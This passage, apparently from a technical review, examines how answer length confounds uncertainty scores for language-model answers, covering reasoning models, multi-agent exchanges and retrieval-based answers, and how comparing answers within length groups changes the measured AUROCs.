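U-Lens has the highest average in both columns for the reasoning models, and length control widens its lead over the best competing method from 0.015 to 0.031. Its average AUROC falls slightly because a rise on Magistral, from 0.657 to 0.683, partly offsets the falls on Gemma 4, from 0.732 to 0.684, and Qwen3.5, from 0.743 to 0.710.

The rise probably comes from mean token entropy, which is a factor in U-Lens. On Magistral, mean token entropy also does better within length groups, by 0.018, and so do DeepConf, Self-Certainty and the mean log-probability. Wrong traces are longer, and an average can fall as a trace grows. When it does, differences in length make the score less accurate over all answers, and grouping by length removes this effect. Cone alignment is computed at a single position, so it avoids this effect, and it does slightly worse within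 length groups on Magistral.

U-Lens's lead is also less consistent across models than the averages suggest. Over all answers, TokUR beats U-Lens on Gemma 4 (0.751), and a plain token count beats U-Lens on Magistral (0.678). U-Lens leads on all three models only when the comparison is among answers of similar length.

Some trained classifiers still do better than U-Lens within length groups. Braun and colleagues put most of their trained classifiers in an appendix instead of the main comparison. They fitted a linear classifier to 256 labelled answers and used another 256 to choose its settings. When the test questions come from the same benchmark, it reaches 0.771 on Gemma 4, 0.756 on Qwen3.5 and 0.720 on Magistral within length groups. All three results are higher than those of U-Lens, though they come from one of the three repetitions. On other benchmarks, the classifier drops to 0.591,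 0.616 and 0.635. U-Lens is therefore the strongest of the tested scores for a user without labelled answers from the same kind of task.

One of these transfers shows a risk of training on labelled answers. A classifier trained on Gemma 4's TriviaQA answers has an AUROC of 0.711 over all answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, but only 0.461 within length groups. The classifier had apparently learned a feature that separates short traces from long ones, and without length control the transfer would have looked successful.

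### Exchanges between agents

Li and colleagues describe an exchange in which an agent picks the correct option in two sentences, with a sequence log-probability of −13.05. After reading the other agents' answers, it picks the same option in a longer explanation, and the log-probability falls to −41.02, although nothing suggests that the agent became less sure. UMAS assigns the second answer a value of −21.16 because it mixes the old value with the new one, which reduces the length effect but doesn't remove it.

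Over all answers, length reaches 0.663 and beats every score computed from the final answer, the best of which is CoCoA* at 0.625. Within length quartiles, length comes last at 0.560.

The results also fit the rule about sums and averages. Sequence log-probability beats perplexity by 0.061 over all answers, but the gap shrinks to 0.005 within length quartiles. Length seems to account for nearly all of the difference on these tasks, where the labels come from exact matching or running code and do not directly penalize wordy answers.

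After length control, UMAS still ranks first and the plain average second, but predictive entropy overtakes CoCoA* and sequence log-probability to rank third. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the ranking is unchanged. The lead of UMAS over the third-ranked score falls from 0.120 (over CoCoA*) to 0.082 (over predictive entropy). Its lead over CoCoA* falls only to 0.105.

Predictive entropy also shows why the gain over length is worth reporting separately. Over all answers, it looks slightly worse than CoCoA* and sequence log-probability, but it improves a length-only model about twice as much as either of them does. The gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 20 settings for predictive entropy, 10 for CoCoA* and 5 for sequence log-probability. UMAS improves the length-only model the most, with a significant gain in 14 settings.

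The gain for UMAS is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Adding 0.056 to the 0.663 for length alone gives 0.719, which is below the 0.745 that UMAS reaches alone. This may be because the regression started from a better length measure. Li and colleagues define length as the token count of the scored text, which for UMAS would be the whole exchange. If the length of the exchange predicts errors better than the length of the final answer, the advantage of UMAS over counting tokens is smaller than it appears in the table. The regression may also have lost some accuracy if they tested it on new questions.

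Two further checks support the claim that UMAS reflects more than length. Adding it to a model that already included the final answer's log-probability and the lengths of the final answer and the exchange raised AUROC by 0.041. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the score from log-probabilities per token, its AUROC over all answers was 0.700, close to the original score's 0.693 within quartiles.

### Answers based on supplied documents

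Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores with a token count on RAGTruth, the collection of responses with human-marked errors. The responses come from Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, the oldest models in this group of studies. For Llama 2 13B, the token count was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.75. The best uncertainty score was AttentionScore, which is computed from the model's attention weights, with an AUROC of 0.69.

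In the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's responses, 27 percent contained an unsupported passage, compared with 85 percent in the longest fifth. Under the any-error rule, a constant rate of errors per token would produce this rise if the longest responses had about six times as many tokens as the shortest. RAGTruth also mixes several kinds of task, so grouping responses by length may partly group them by task.

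Within the fifths, the token count had a mean AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, depending on the model. The results for the uncertainty scores differed more between models. Sequence log-probability and claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether likely alternative words would change the meaning of a claim, stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups for Mistral but fell to chance or below for both Llama models. AttentionScore improved with length on Llama 2 13B, from 0.50 in one group to 0.77 in another, but not on Mistral. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that length alone does not explain the performance of every score. For the Llama models, though, sequence log-probability, a popular baseline, is almost uninformative once length is held fixed.

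Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, report much higher figures with matched samples. They asked four models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved passages. To get unsupported answers, they prompted the model to make one local change, such as a different name, date or number, and kept the result only if an LLM judge found it unsupported. They then matched supported and unsupported answers by word count, which left 746 to 2,208 answers for each combination of model and question set. In these samples, length had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530 and perplexity 0.811 to 0.908.

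Perplexity contains information other than length in this test, since the two groups have the same lengths. But Ansari and Agrahari give no AUROCs from before the matching, so readers can't calculate how much length control lowered them. The errors are also artificial. A detail that conflicts with the passage the model was given is likely to be an improbable token, and the answers have a mean length under 31 words, so averaging over tokens dilutes its effect only moderately.

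Perplexity did much worse on errors that models had made on their own. Its mean AUROC was 0.584 on 875 answers from RAGTruth, although the models that computed the perplexity had not written those answers, which may have lowered the figure. When a model received only the top-ranked passage, perplexity sometimes did worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.285 in one combination of model and question set and 0.200 in another, though the second figure rests on only seven supported answers out of 100. With a second passage, the AUROCs in the same two combinations were 0.754 and 0.757. A high AUROC in a matched sample may therefore not hold for other kinds of error, such as those a model makes when it answers from memory because the passage lacks the fact.

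### Length left within groups

Answers in the same group still differ in length, so grouping removes only part of the length effect. If the logarithm of length is normally distributed, with the same spread among right and wrong answers, an AUROC for length of 0.66 over all answers falls to about 0.56 within quartiles, and one of 0.69 falls to about 0.53 within ten groups. The measured values are 0.560 for the agents and 0.524 for the reasoning models, so the width of the groups could explain nearly all of length's remaining ability to separate right from wrong answers.

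A score that tracks length also benefits from the length differences that remain within each quartile. In the results for agents, sequence log-probability and CoCoA* exceed length by less than 0.03 within quartiles, so comparing them with length's 0.560 shows what they add more fairly than comparing them with 0.5.

Answer lengths would vary less within narrower groups, but each group would contain fewer errors. Gemma 4 answers 89 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so an average group of 100 contains about 11 wrong answers. If a score's true AUROC is 0.70, its estimate from one such group has a standard error of about 0.09. Estimates from the quartiles in the agent study are no more precise, because each quartile contains only about 50 questions. Averaging over groups, benchmarks and models reduces this noise, so the large differences in the table are more reliable than any result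 for a single model and benchmark.

Errors also tend to concentrate in the groups with the longest answers. A group of short answers may have only one or two wrong answers, or none, in which case its AUROC is undefined. Weighting by group size gives a group with two errors as much influence as a group of the same size with forty. Weighting by the number of pairs of right and wrong answers avoids this, but it favours groups with a balanced mix of the two, as in the example with short and long answers.

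Answers cut off at a token limit are long and usually count as wrong, so they can bring back the length effect within the longest group. Suppose that group has 100 answers, of which 40 hit the limit and are marked wrong, and half of the other 60 are right. Even if length is unrelated to correctness among the finished answers, it predicts errors in the whole group with an AUROC of 0.79, because every cut-off answer is longer than every finished one.

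Braun and colleagues avoid this by excluding answers that were cut off or had no readable result, but this also removes some of the hardest cases. For Qwen3.5 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, they scored an average of 926 answers out of 1,000, and 87.0 percent of those were right. If the other 74 counted as wrong, they would make up about 38 percent of all errors.

The tester must also choose which length to hold fixed. Braun and colleagues count every generated token, including the reasoning. That suits scores computed over the reasoning, but the only length that affects a label based on word overlap is that of the final answer. One 5,000-token trace can end in a bare name and another in a long sentence, so grouping by total length would leave the label's length penalty in place.

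### When length is part of the signal

If error or doubt makes answers longer, comparing only answers of similar length removes real information. A score that responds to doubt will then rise with length even without a length bias, and the comparison discards this valid part of its performance along with any artefact.

The choice of measure matters for TokUR on Gemma 4, where its AUROC is 0.751 over all answers and 0.651 within length groups. A user who wants to recheck the most doubtful answers has to compare long answers with short ones, so 0.751 is the relevant figure as long as length keeps predicting errors in the same way. But token count alone reaches 0.701 on the same answers. Braun and colleagues do not report how much TokUR adds to a model that already includes length, which would show more directly whether the five extra passes are worthwhile.

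Grouping answers by length can also make a score look informative when it cannot detect errors by itself. Suppose half of the questions ask for detail and, independently, half of the answers are wrong. An answer is long if the question asks for detail or the answer is wrong, and short otherwise. A score that is high whenever the question does not ask for detail has an AUROC of 0.50 over all answers. Every short answer is right, so only the long group contains both right and wrong answers to compare. In that group the score has an AUROC of 0.75, because a long answer to a question that did not ask for detail must be wrong. A system that used the score without also using answer length would do no better than chance.
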